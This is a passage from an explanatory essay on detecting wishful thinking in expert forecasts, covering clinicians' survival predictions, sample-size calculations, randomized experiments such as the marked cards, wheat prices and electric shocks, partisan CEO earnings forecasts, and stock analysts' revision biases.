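The doctors' averages were all slightly too low, but clinicians in the same study looked optimistic when they had to choose between "days", "weeks" and "months" or longer. The answers that doctors and nurses agreed on were too optimistic for 27% of patients and too pessimistic for 11%.

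The form of the question may explain much of this contrast. Suppose a patient has a 45% chance of living for months, a 35% chance of living for weeks and a 20% chance of living for days. The best single answer is "months", which will be too optimistic 55% of the time and never too pessimistic, because it is the longest category. Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, also found that doctors' average probabilities nearly matched actual survival among 1,757 hospital patients with advanced cancer. They suggest that doctors may be better at judging the risk of death by a given date than at judging when a patient will die.

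Stone and colleagues' study also differed from the Chicago study in its doctors, most of whom worked in palliative care and had known the patient for less than a week. Their forecasts were accurate on average, but some doctors may have been too hopeful and others too gloomy.

How researchers select patients can also bias the result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, found that oncologists in South Korea underestimated survival for 43.5% of patients and overestimated it for 23%. But the researchers included only patients whose oncologists expected them to live less than a year, and 32% of them lived longer. A patient whose oncologist wrongly expected them to live for three years would have been left out. An analyst should therefore never use the forecasts to decide which questions to include.

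These studies can't fully test for wishful thinking because survival is the welcome outcome for nearly every patient. Without dreaded or neutral outcomes for comparison, researchers can't tell wishful thinking from a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Even the accurate averages in England and Wales could reflect wishful thinking offset by caution. Researchers could test for it better by comparing a doctor's forecasts for her own patients with her forecasts for similar patients she has never met, since she probably cares more about her own.

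### How many forecasts the test needs

Even an unbiased expert makes large errors on individual events. If she correctly gives an event a 30% chance, her error (forecast minus outcome) will be −0.7 if it happens and +0.3 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of these errors is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 46 percentage points, so a bias of a few points is hard to see.

The number of independent questions needed in each group is

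n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a spread of 0.46 and a difference of 10 points between the average signed errors for welcome and dreaded events,

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.46² / 0.10² ≈ 330

The analyst needs about 330 resolved questions in each group, or 660 in all. A difference of 20 points would require about 83 in each group, and a difference of 5 points would require about 1,330 in each. The energy expert's 12-point difference comes from 100 questions of each kind. Its standard error is 6.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

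Forecasts that distinguish better between events have a smaller spread. The doctors' 30-day forecasts in Stone and colleagues' study had a spread of about 0.41, which would reduce the requirement from 330 to about 265. Good reference probabilities help much more because they avoid the noise in the outcomes, though the analyst has to trust them. For events with a chance near 50%, a 10-point difference is equivalent to a tilt of about 0.2 in log-odds. An analyst with reliable references could detect that tilt with about 25 outcomes of each kind.

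The calculation assumes that each question provides separate evidence, which is not true of questions that share a cause. Suppose the energy expert forecasts whether ten wind farms will open on time, and all ten depend on one turbine manufacturer. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, she may be wrong about all ten because of a single piece of bad luck. When questions come in clusters of equal size, a standard approximation is

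effective number = number of questions / (1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation)

If 330 questions fall into clusters of ten, and the errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 89 independent questions (330/3.7). To match 330 independent questions, the analyst would need about 1,220 in each group.

Adding experts doesn't solve this problem. If 50 experts forecast the same election, the analyst has 50 forecasts but only one outcome. Comparing experts on opposite sides who forecast the same event reduces the problem. An unexpected result raises or lowers everyone's signed error by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between the two sides.

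### Shared wishes and distant events

Checking forecasts against outcomes can reveal a bias that every expert shares, which comparing the experts with one another can't do. The panel of medical researchers seemed unbiased because they agreed with one another, yet they all overestimated the chances of welcome decisions by a drug regulator and underestimated the chances of dreaded ones. Over many such decisions, their signed errors would average about +17.5 points for welcome outcomes and −9 points for dreaded ones. About 40 independent decisions of each kind would be enough to detect a difference that large.

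The analyst would still have to find out why the experts were wrong. *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* reports that 59% of doctors' forecasts were too optimistic. It suggests this was partly because doctors relied on an earlier figure of five months for average survival, while the median in the new study was three. Doctors who learned the same outdated figure could make the same mistake whatever they hoped for. An unforeseeable event can also make a whole profession look biased, just as the shocks under Republican presidents complicate the comparison of partisan economists' accuracy.

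The test is of little use for a one-off event, because a single outcome can't show whether a forecast was wishful. If the event is also distant, such as the first successful fusion power plant opening by 2050, the outcome would come too late for someone who must decide now whether to rely on the forecast.

Scoring only the events that have already happened creates another bias. Suppose an expert gives each of ten technologies a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and exactly five do. If three arrive by 2030 and an analyst scores only those, the average signed error will be −0.5, and the expert will seem far too pessimistic. The analyst should wait for a common deadline and score every question due by then, including those about technologies that didn't arrive.

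Someone checking a forecast for 2050 can test the expert on short-term questions in the meantime, and some forecasts about AI have already resolved. But a good record on next year's events is only indirect evidence about the 2050 forecast. Evidence about the distant future is usually weaker, which leaves more room for a wish to influence the forecast, and the expert may also care much more about the distant event than the near ones.

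## Experiments on whether the wish causes the forecast

Even a long record of forecasts that favor the outcome an expert wants can't show that her wish caused this, because whatever drew her to her field may explain both her hopes and her forecasts. An experimenter can rule this out by randomly assigning which outcome each participant wants.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of 500 economists. After heads, she promises $200 to the economist's favourite charity if inflation exceeds 3% next year. After tails, she promises the same sum if it doesn't. The two groups will have about the same training, information, politics and habits with numbers, because none of these affects how a coin lands. If r₁ and r₂ are the groups' average desirability ratings for high inflation and s is the desirability slope, then

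difference in average log-odds = s × (r₁ − r₂) + chance

The forecasts can't have caused the difference in wishes either, because the coin toss came first.

An experiment that assigns people different wishes must keep everything else that could affect their forecasts the same. In experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), which Mayraz discusses, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted how much the judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted larger awards than the defendants did. But participants may have concentrated on the arguments for their own side while preparing the case, and then based their predictions on what they remembered best. Giving both groups the same evidence isn't enough if their roles lead them to study different parts of it.

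### The marked cards

Irwin (1953) tested undergraduates with an experiment that Marks had devised for children:

1. The experimenter shows the participant a pack of cards and states what share of them are marked: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
2. The experimenter says whether it is a winning pack, in which a marked card gains a point, or a losing pack, in which a marked card costs a point.
3. The participant says whether she expects to draw a marked card.
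4. She draws a card.
5. They repeat this with the other packs, so that each share of marked cards comes up once in a winning pack and once in a losing one.

Both packs in a pair have the same chance of a marked card, so only the wish differs. A participant who always named the likelier result, and guessed at random when half the cards were marked, would expect a marked card 50% of the time with either kind of pack. Irwin's students expected one 61% of the time with winning packs and 48% with losing packs. Marks's children were far more hopeful. When only 10% of the cards were marked, almost half expected a marked card from the winning pack, and none expected one from the losing pack.

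The psychologist Rotter objected in 1954 that participants might just be naming the card they hoped for, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. People who draw their own card may also think they can influence the result. Budescu and Bruderman (1995) had the experimenter choose the card for some participants, and in two of their three experiments this made no difference.

Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied what participants wanted, and combined the results that came with enough detail:

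| What participants judged | Type of answer | Participants | Average effect of the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and other less random events | Probability | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that wanting an outcome makes the odds that people predict it 2.26 times as high. For example, 60% of people might predict it when they want it and 40% when they don't. This is a substantial effect. It tended to be largest when half the cards were marked, but that pattern could be due to chance.

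Participants showed no clear effect when they gave probabilities for games of chance (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12 standard deviations). If the standard deviation of people's answers is 15 percentage points, the wish could have raised them by no more than about two points. But someone who knows that 30% of the cards are marked can answer 30%. Experts rarely have such a number to copy, so this result is weak evidence about how wishes affect their forecasts.

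The third row is closer to what experts do, but its average of 0.20 is a poor guide to what would happen in a new setting because it combines only five experiments, with very different results. In two of them, Price (2000) put people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest. Participants rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, participants earned more if a teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. They may have thought about how well their teammate would do and forgotten that the opponent would face the same questions.

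*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) describes a series of experiments that mostly failed to find the effect. In the first four, as Krizan and Windschitl report, people judged the chance of drawing a certain colour and stood to win money if it came up. Two showed no significant effect, and in the other two the estimates leaned slightly the opposite way. Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used imaginary contests, such as two firms competing for a contract. Asking people to imagine that they owned shares in one firm made no difference, but promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular side won raised its estimated chances a little. In a final experiment, people could win a ticket depending on whether the Dow Jones share index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and their estimates showed no bias. However, they were also offered $20 for the most accurate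 answer, and their comments suggested that this might have suppressed the bias.

These failures count against a strong bias that affects every judgment, but less against one that appears only when the evidence is unclear and people really care about the outcome.

### Predictions and probability judgments

*The desirability bias in predictions* (2010) suggests that people often estimate probabilities realistically but lean toward the outcome they want when they have to make a yes-or-no prediction. Someone who thinks a match is nearly even has little reason to pick one team over the other, so she picks the one she supports.

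Park and colleagues tested the difference with real contests, without giving participants stated odds. They tossed a coin to assign 269 students to the red or the white team in a recorded college basketball game, and promised them a chocolate bar if their team won. The students watched about six minutes of the game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Some students then said which team they thought would win, and others said which team was more likely to win. Both questions had only two possible answers, so any difference in the answers had to come from the wording.

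In a second experiment, 314 students followed an obstacle race between two runners, one of whom led throughout. If their assigned runner won, they would do a pleasant task, such as rating animal memes; if he lost, they would have to write about a personal defeat or lost opportunity. The table gives the percentage of students who favoured their own side.

| Students' own side | "Will win" | "More likely to win" |
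|---|---|---|
| Basketball, team ahead | 76.3% | 70.5% |
| Basketball, team behind | 74.1% | 31.1% |
| Race, runner ahead | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Race, runner behind | 82.3% | 44.2% |

The wording mainly affected students whose side was behind. When students assigned to the trailing basketball team were asked to predict the winner, about three-quarters chose their own team. When they were asked which team was more likely to win, fewer than a third chose it.

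Asking about likelihood did not always remove the bias. It did in the basketball experiment, where 70.5% of one group and 68.9% of the other thought the red team was more likely to win. But in the race, 44.2% of the students assigned to the trailing runner thought he was more likely to win, compared with 15.3% of those assigned to the leader. A third group rated the runners' relative chances on a six-point scale and was about equally biased. Park and colleagues note that only the race participants knew in advance that they would make a prediction. This may have led them to interpret the evidence in their runner's favour while watching, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

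An analyst should therefore ask experts "How likely is it that a fusion plant will supply the grid by 2040?" rather than "Will a fusion plant supply the grid by 2040?". Asking them to answer the second question carefully is unlikely to be enough. In a small follow-up, Park and colleagues asked 53 students for their "best assessment" of which team would win, and 77.3% still chose their own team. An analyst should also not compare yes-or-no answers from one survey with probabilities from another, because the difference in wording alone could make the first group look more wishful.

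A yes-or-no prediction may still help anticipate what an expert will do. Park and colleagues cite evidence that people's preparations for an event follow their predictions more closely than they follow their likelihood judgments. An investor who gives a start-up a 40% chance of success but predicts that it will succeed may not prepare for its failure.

### Wheat prices and electric shocks

Mayraz found a bias in numerical forecasts too. He recruited 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics. Each looked at 12 price charts and, for each chart, forecast a later price of wheat, which could be from £4,000 to £16,000. Students in the role of "farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000, and those in the role of "bakers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell below £16,000. In the standard sessions, both could earn up to another £1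 for an accurate forecast. One randomly chosen chart determined each student's earnings.

On average, the farmers forecast a price £452 higher than the bakers did (standard error £123), a gap of nearly 4% of the possible range. This excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes misstated their best guess. With them included, the gap is £390. This is the safer estimate, because dropping people for what they say after the experiment can make the randomly assigned groups less alike.

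A cautious farmer might have forecast a low price so that she would at least win the accuracy bonus if the price was bad for her. A cautious baker might have forecast a high price for the same reason. Such hedging would have narrowed the gap between farmers' and bakers' forecasts, so it can't explain the gap. Mayraz also considered whether students who thought prices were unpredictable had just entered the price they wanted. If so, the less confident students should have been more biased, but their gap was £276, compared with £628 among the more confident.

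Lahav and Santo's later wheat experiment found wishful betting but no wishful beliefs. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the earlier result, and not to treat bets as a direct measure of belief. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may avoid betting on an outcome they dread because it feels like betting against themselves.

Fear of a bad outcome can also bias people's judgment of what they have just seen. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues describe four experiments with 1,116 participants. In the first, a striped pattern tilted to the left or right appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants had to say which way it tilted. If it tilted in one of the two directions, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the chance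 of a shock, and they earned money for being right. The other experiments replaced shocks with losses of money.

Wishful thinking should make people more accurate about safe patterns and less accurate about dangerous ones, because it pushes their answers toward "safe" in both cases. Across the four experiments, participants identified 78.0% of safe patterns correctly and 69.7% of dangerous ones. Any distraction from fear should have lowered both figures, because participants faced the threat before every pattern. The overall gap was 8.3 percentage points, but it ranged from about 4 points in the first experiment to 17 in the second.

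Participants in the first experiment also reported how confident they were in each answer, and were rewarded for reporting their confidence honestly. The bias in these probability judgments was about as large as the bias in the answers. People can therefore be wishful about probabilities when they have to work them out from unclear evidence.

### Clearer evidence and payments for accuracy

Clearer evidence reduced the bias in both lines of research, as Mayraz's model predicts. In Mayraz's experiment, the farmers' and bakers' forecasts differed by £269 on the six charts that students found easiest to forecast and by £635 on the other six. In Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment, the gap between safe and dangerous patterns was about 2 percentage points when the tilt was easy to see and about 8 when it was hardest to see.

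Paying people to be accurate helped much less. In the card experiments that Krizan and Windschitl combined, the odds ratio was 2.31 without an incentive for accuracy and 2.09 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They warn that there were too few studies to conclude that incentives don't matter.

Mayraz varied the largest possible accuracy bonus from £1 to £5. Some models, in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, predict that this increase would shrink the gap between farmers and bakers to a fifth of its size. Instead, the gap was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. With so few students in each condition, the increase in the gap may be due to chance, and the larger bonus could have reduced the gap by as much as £175, but a reduction to a fifth is very unlikely.

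Larger rewards for correct answers didn't reduce the bias in most of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments either. In the second, the bias was 16.6 percentage points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 when it could earn £8. Participants tried harder for the larger reward, taking longer and saying they concentrated more, but extra effort is of little use once the pattern has disappeared from the screen.

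The researchers therefore designed a task in which effort would improve accuracy. Participants had up to 40 seconds to say whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they had time to count them. Overall, a larger bonus made them slightly more accurate but didn't clearly reduce the bias. However, the 38% who said afterwards that they had sometimes counted the dots did show less bias with the larger bonus. They also became more accurate and spent about a third longer on each answer. These participants may have differed from the others in ways besides counting, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. But it fits the other results, including those for the football fans, who couldn't work out the winner and stayed optimistic when Simmons and Massey offered them $50.

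Paying experts for accuracy is therefore most likely to help when they can get better evidence by working harder. A payment might lead an engineer to look up how long 40 earlier reactors took to build. It will probably do less for her forecast about 2050 if she has already read everything relevant.

### From volunteers to professionals

Mayraz, Park and colleagues, and Engelmann and colleagues tested mainly students and paid online participants. Their results show that a wish can bias a forecast, but not how large the bias is among professionals. Engelmann and colleagues doubt that their effect sizes would predict those in any particular application, because the sizes depended so much on the task.

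Professionals know more than the Oxford students, which should leave less room for wishes, and many are used to giving probabilities. The students had probably never forecast a commodity price before. But experts work on harder questions, and their expertise can't remove uncertainty that the evidence doesn't resolve. Mayraz suggests checking whether informed experts disagree. If they disagree, as they often do about markets, politics and war, enough uncertainty probably remains for wishes to have an effect.

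Professionals also have more at stake than a chocolate bar or a few pounds. An economist may have defended a theory for 20 years, and a founder may have her savings in the company whose success she is forecasting. The experiments don't establish that the bias grows in proportion to the stakes. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, participants became more anxious, but the bias rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In Mayraz's experiment, halving the farmers' and bakers' stakes roughly halved the gap between their forecasts, but those sessions had too few students for him to be confident of the difference.

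Engelmann and colleagues found that individual participants were fairly consistent from trial to trial, but some leaned toward the outcome they feared. Even if professionals as a group were as wishful as these volunteers, an analyst couldn't assume that a particular expert was.

Liefgreen and colleagues found the opposite bias in weather professionals, who rated severe impacts as likelier than equally probable minor ones. This is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from one group to another. However, the professionals' job is to warn people, and someone guessing the tilt of a pattern had nothing comparable at stake.

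The experiment with 500 economists would test professionals more directly. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.8 in log-odds, 250 economists in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, which is about 5 percentage points for an event near 50%. About 50 economists would be enough if each answered ten unrelated questions, with a new coin toss for each question. The experimenter should ask for probabilities and tell the economists which outcome would earn the donation only after they have read the evidence. If the bias appeared only when they knew beforehand, the wish was probably affecting how they read the evidence.

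Even this experiment would measure only the effect of the promised donation. Economists who already hoped for low inflation would be equally common in both groups, so comparing the groups would not show the effect of that hope.

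## Ruling out other explanations

Outside an experiment, experts choose their own careers, investments and politics, so their forecasts can lean toward what they want for reasons other than wishful thinking. They may have entered the field because they already expected it to succeed, or they may know something that outsiders don't. They also might not believe the number they publish. To show that such forecasts are wishful, a researcher has to find cases where wishful thinking would lead to different results from the other explanations, and check which results occur.

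Company forecasts are useful for ruling out other explanations because executives publish numbers, learn the result within about a year, and want their companies to do well. They also spend money based on what they expect, which gives some indication of whether they believe their forecasts.

### Chief executives and the president

In *CEO partisan bias and management earnings forecast bias*, Stuart, Wang and Willis (2025) asked whether US chief executives are more optimistic about profits when their own party holds the White House. According to Smith School of Business' *Why Partisan CEOs Wear Rose-Coloured Glasses*, the researchers assigned executives to the party that received more of their donations in the election cycles before the presidential elections of 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016. They then compared companies' forecasts of annual earnings from 2005 to 2018. In the sample, 28% of the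 executives were aligned with the president's party.

Companies with aligned executives issued more optimistically biased forecasts, partly because they overestimated customer demand. They also overinvested more. The bias was smaller among executives who had more experience with their company and better results.

Republican and Democratic executives may also have different forecasting habits. Elnahas, Gao and colleagues found in *CEO Political Ideology and Voluntary Forward-Looking Disclosure* that Republican executives disclose information more often, earlier and more accurately than Democratic ones. The period includes presidents of both parties, so a researcher can cancel out any such difference that stays constant, as in the comparison of partisan economists.

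*New Research Uncovers the Impact of Partisan Politics on Company Earnings Guidance* (Finch, 2023) describes another study, in which aligned executives were also more optimistic in their earnings guidance and other company disclosures. In *Partisan alignment of CEOs and US president increases biased optimism* (Niccum, 2022), Mehmet Kara, one of the researchers, calls this "partisan euphoria" and says executives think, "My guy is leading the country, so everything is much better." He may be right, but optimistic disclosures don't show what an executive privately expected.

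### Whether the experts believe their forecasts

An optimistic forecast can benefit a chief executive by raising her company's share price, whether or not she believes it. But strategic forecasting explains the partisan pattern only if optimism benefits her more under a president she supports. A donor might, for example, talk up the economy to help that president. Her private expectations should then be lower than her published ones, whereas a wishful executive believes what she publishes.

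Investors' reactions don't show whether aligned executives believed their own forecasts. Stuart and colleagues found that investors failed to discount these forecasts, and that the companies' shares later earned lower abnormal returns (returns beyond those expected from the market's movements). Investors were apparently misled, but the executives may have misled themselves too. If anything, a dishonest forecast is more profitable when investors believe it.

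The overinvestment is better evidence of sincerity. An executive who privately expects to sell 100,000 machines, but announces 120,000 to lift the share price, has little reason to build a factory for 120,000. This isn't conclusive, since some executives like running large companies and others may invest to make a forecast look credible. Executives' personal share dealings would help show whether they believe their forecasts. An executive who predicts record profits while selling most of her own shares probably doesn't believe her prediction.

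A more direct test is to ask a random half of the experts for a public forecast under their own names and the other half for a confidential one. Suppose the reference probability is 40%, the public forecasts average 60% and the confidential ones average 50%. In log-odds, the public forecasts are 0.81 above the reference and the confidential ones 0.41, so about half of the excess comes from having an audience. The rest is probably sincere, but it could come from something other than wishful thinking.

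Ito's yen forecasters were anonymous, while the economists whom Kay and colleagues studied gave their names. In both groups, forecasts differed in the direction that wishful thinking predicts, so an audience doesn't seem necessary for such a gap. But the two surveys involved different people and questions, so comparing them can't show how much an audience adds to the gap.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to promise political experts anonymity before they would take part in a study lasting almost 20 years. They were still overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. LeCompte's review of the 2005 book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that wanting to sway an audience appeared unrelated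 to accuracy. These results suggest that experts can be sincerely wrong, though not necessarily because of wishful thinking.

Paying experts for accuracy helps test whether they believe their forecasts, because misstating a belief then costs them money. Suppose an expert earns $1,000 minus $1,000 times her squared error. If she believes the probability is 45% but states 60%, the misstatement costs her an average of $1,000 × 0.15², or $22.50. That might be enough to keep a student honest, but not an executive whose share options gain $50,000 from an optimistic forecast. A researcher therefore has to compare this loss with what the expert gains by misstating her belief.

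Larger payments didn't remove the bias among Mayraz's students or Simmons and Massey's football fans, so most of these people probably believed their forecasts. But they had no shareholders to impress, so the results don't show that executives believe theirs. Even if a payment reduced the bias, that wouldn't prove that people had been misstating their beliefs, because payments can also make people examine the evidence more carefully.

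### People who already expected success

Selection can create a correlation between stakes and forecasts even when everyone is sincere and wishes don't affect their estimates. Suppose the evidence gives a fusion company a 30% chance of success, and engineers' estimates are scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. If the more hopeful half join the company, their estimates will average about 45%, and the other half's about 18%. The engineers who joined also own shares in the company, so a survey would find that shareholders are much more optimistic than other engineers.

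If the company's employees are more optimistic than outsiders only because optimists chose to join, the gap existed before they joined. Wishful thinking should widen it afterwards. A researcher can test this by asking job applicants for a forecast and asking all of them again a year later, including those who didn't take the job. Selection alone would, if anything, shrink the gap, because some people will have joined when their estimate was unusually high and will later return to their normal view. A growing gap fits wishful thinking, but the employees may also have learned something encouraging. Engineers whose employer transferred them to the project are a useful comparison because they didn't choose it.

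Elections provide a similar check on the chief executives. An executive who had her job and her party before the vote can't have chosen either because of the result, so selection is unlikely to explain why she becomes more optimistic when her candidate wins.

Research on the *Annual Conference* page of the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research (ABFER) finds that stock analysts, who forecast companies' results for investors, tend to join brokerage firms whose other analysts share their politics. If one brokerage is hopeful about every company, its analysts' optimism could be wrongly attributed to their politics. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* addresses this with two comparisons. The first is between two analysts who cover the same company at the same time, when only one shares the chief executive's politics, which controls for the company's prospects. The second is between one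 analyst's forecasts for companies whose executives support different parties, which controls for the analyst's own habits.

### Different theories, inside knowledge and control

Two experts with no preference about an outcome will still disagree about it if they have different ideas of how the world works, as Kay and colleagues suggest Republicans and Democrats do about tax cuts. That disagreement should also appear in forecasts for places where the same mechanism operates but the experts don't care about the result. A researcher could ask American economists from both parties what an identical tax cut would do in Portugal. If they disagree about how tax cuts work, the gap between their forecasts should be about as large as it is for the United States. If each group just wants its own president to succeed, the gap should mostly disappear.

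The research on stock analysts offers some support for differing theories, rather than wishful thinking, as an explanation. From transcripts of companies' calls with investors, the researchers conclude that analysts interpret executives' statements through their own political views. They weigh company news and economic news differently, and don't need to know the executive's party to do so. A hope that a fellow Republican will succeed can't influence an analyst who doesn't know that the executive is a Republican. Wishes may still have helped to form the analysts' political views.

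Private information is an especially plausible explanation when the forecasters are executives. According to the Smith School of Business article, executives use political donations to get inside information about policy and to ease regulatory oversight. An executive who is friendly with the governing party may know that a large contract is coming, so she both welcomes the administration and has good reason to expect higher profits.

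Someone with good private information should be right more often than outsiders. If an executive gives 60% to events that outsiders put at 40%, and her information justifies it, about 60% of those events will happen. With 47 independent forecasts, a researcher has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% rate from a 40% rate. The aligned executives' earnings forecasts were too optimistic compared with actual earnings, so inside knowledge doesn't explain the bias. If an event is too distant to check, the expert could show her evidence in confidence to a colleague with no stake in the outcome. If the colleague reaches a similar forecast, the evidence is probably enough to explain hers.

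An optimistic forecast may also be accurate because the forecaster can influence the outcome. A chief executive who badly wants to earn $2 a share can postpone maintenance or push the sales staff harder. But this control gives her no reason to be optimistic about a rival company or the national economy. Wishful thinking can affect those forecasts too, if she cares about the outcomes.

Executives' control over results can also hide wishful thinking. If they work harder or adjust the accounts to reach a forecast they have announced, the result moves closer to it and the measured bias shrinks. The aligned executives may have started out even more optimistic than their final errors indicate.

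### When a false alarm is the safer mistake

The caution that may have led weather professionals to overstate severe impacts can also inflate forecasts of welcome outcomes. An investor who could lose $1 million by backing a start-up that fails, but miss a $50 million gain by ignoring one that succeeds, may prefer to overestimate the chances of success. Her forecasts will look wishful even if she overestimates deliberately.

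The size of the effect is easy to work out if an expert wants to minimise squared errors but counts them w times as heavily when the event happens as when it doesn't. Her best forecast is then

stated log-odds = believed log-odds + ln w

If a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 10% and sets w at 4, she should state about 31%. The extra term has the same form as a wish, so an analyst who sees only the forecasts could confuse the two. The analyst can distinguish them by checking her forecasts of events she dreads, because a wish lowers those forecasts and a fear of missing the event raises them.

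Tetlock encountered this defence in *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of the experts said they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock responded by adjusting the scores. Such an adjustment is meant to penalise a false alarm less than a missed disaster.

Suppose 10 of 100 possible disasters happen. One expert gave each of the 100 a 30% chance, and another gave each a 10% chance. Their ordinary Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.09, so the second expert did better. If errors on the disasters that happened count three times as much as errors on the others, the scores become 0.23 and 0.25, and the first expert does better. The order changes once that weight exceeds 2.25.

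Tetlock tested whether adjustments would make his least accurate experts as accurate as the others. He called them hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything, while the more accurate foxes drew on many smaller ones. Collins reports that none of the adjustments for deliberate caution eliminated the difference in accuracy. A fear of missing disasters also can't explain why some hedgehogs overestimated the chance of change for the better. According to LeCompte, Tetlock also allowed for difficult questions, disputed outcomes and near misses, and only implausibly generous credit for near misses would have made the hedgehogs as accurate as the foxes.

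These results compare two styles of thinking, so some individual experts may still have exaggerated on purpose. A researcher can use the same approach to judge whether an expert's excuse is reasonable. An expert who gives 30% to disasters that happen 10% of the time would need a w of about 3.9. A flood forecaster could defend that, but not a w of 100. The expert should state her w before the outcomes are known, because it is easy to decide afterwards that she was only being careful. Collins says Tetlock's experts often pleaded that they had nearly been right, but almost never accepted the same excuse from people who had predicted the opposite.

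Scoring adjustments can also change which forecasters look accurate. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Scoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 increased this advantage, while scoring them as if a nuclear war had happened eliminated it. The researchers also point out that specialists have a career incentive to make the danger they study seem large. That would be a strategic reason to overstate a dreaded outcome, and keeping forecasts confidential should reduce it.

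### Stock analysts who want to be right

Forecasters may also wish for something other than a particular outcome. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) proposes that stock analysts enjoy believing their forecasts will be accurate, so they persuade themselves that their information is more reliable than it is. Because this makes their forecasts worse, they weigh the pleasure of feeling confident against the harm of being wrong. They also want to stay close to the consensus, the average forecast of all the analysts who cover the company.

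Suppose a stock analyst's private information and the public news both suggest that a company will grow 12 points faster than normal. If each deserves as much weight as the company's normal growth, the most accurate forecast is 8 points above normal. In the model, an unbiased analyst who cares half as much about matching the consensus as about accuracy will forecast 7.5. She underreacts because she relies less on information her colleagues don't have. If fooling herself has almost no downside for her, she will overreact, ignoring the normal growth rate and forecasting 12.

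If the information instead suggests growth 12 points below normal, the self-deceiving analyst will forecast 12 points below. She is as gloomy after bad news as she is hopeful after good news, so her desirability slope is zero. This is closer to overconfidence as defined in the earlier tests, although Banerjee and colleagues call it wishful thinking. The model in Burgh and Melo's *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2024) is closer to the usual meaning. As in Augias and Barreto's model, the forecaster is penalized for thinking good outcomes more likely than the evidence supports. With one common measure of that penalty, doubling it halves the slope.

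Banerjee and colleagues tested their model on 2007–2025 forecasts of companies' earnings per share and capital spending (money spent on things like buildings and equipment). They checked whether a revision predicts the later error (the result minus the forecast). A positive coefficient means analysts revised too little, and a negative one means they revised too much. With a coefficient of −0.072, for example, an analyst who raises a capital spending forecast by $100 million will tend to overshoot by $7.2 million.

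| Forecasts | Earnings per share | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, main sample | +0.058 | −0.072 |
| Consensus, main sample | +0.107 | −0.025 |
| Individuals, 1–2 years ahead | +0.042 | −0.069 |
| Individuals, 3 or more years ahead | −0.110 | −0.105 |
| Consensus, 1–2 years ahead | +0.028 | −0.087 |
| Consensus, 3 or more years ahead | −0.294 | −0.329 |
| Individuals newest to the company | +0.080 | −0.044 |
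| Other individuals | +0.063 | −0.078 |

The main sample includes only analysts who forecast both earnings and capital spending for the same company on the same day, so different people or companies can't explain why the signs differ. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the consequences of being wrong. Earnings results come out quickly and affect analysts' reputations, so analysts keep their beliefs realistic and stay near the consensus, which makes them underreact. Few people check forecasts of capital spending, so analysts risk little by trusting their information too much.

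The model predicts more overreaction in long-range forecasts, which take years to check, and among experienced analysts, whom Banerjee and colleagues assume to be under less scrutiny. The evidence mostly fits. Individual earnings forecasts shift from underreaction to overreaction at longer horizons, though the same shift for capital spending is small enough to be due to chance. Longer-range earnings forecasts also differ from one another about twice as much as shorter-range ones. The model predicts this, but so does almost any theory in which the distant future is harder to forecast.

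Experienced analysts overreacted more to news about capital spending. If experience simply made analysts more rational, both coefficients should move toward zero. Experienced chief executives, by contrast, were less prone to partisan bias. Both findings may be right, because the studies measure different errors in different jobs, but a researcher can't assume that experience either reduces or worsens a bias.

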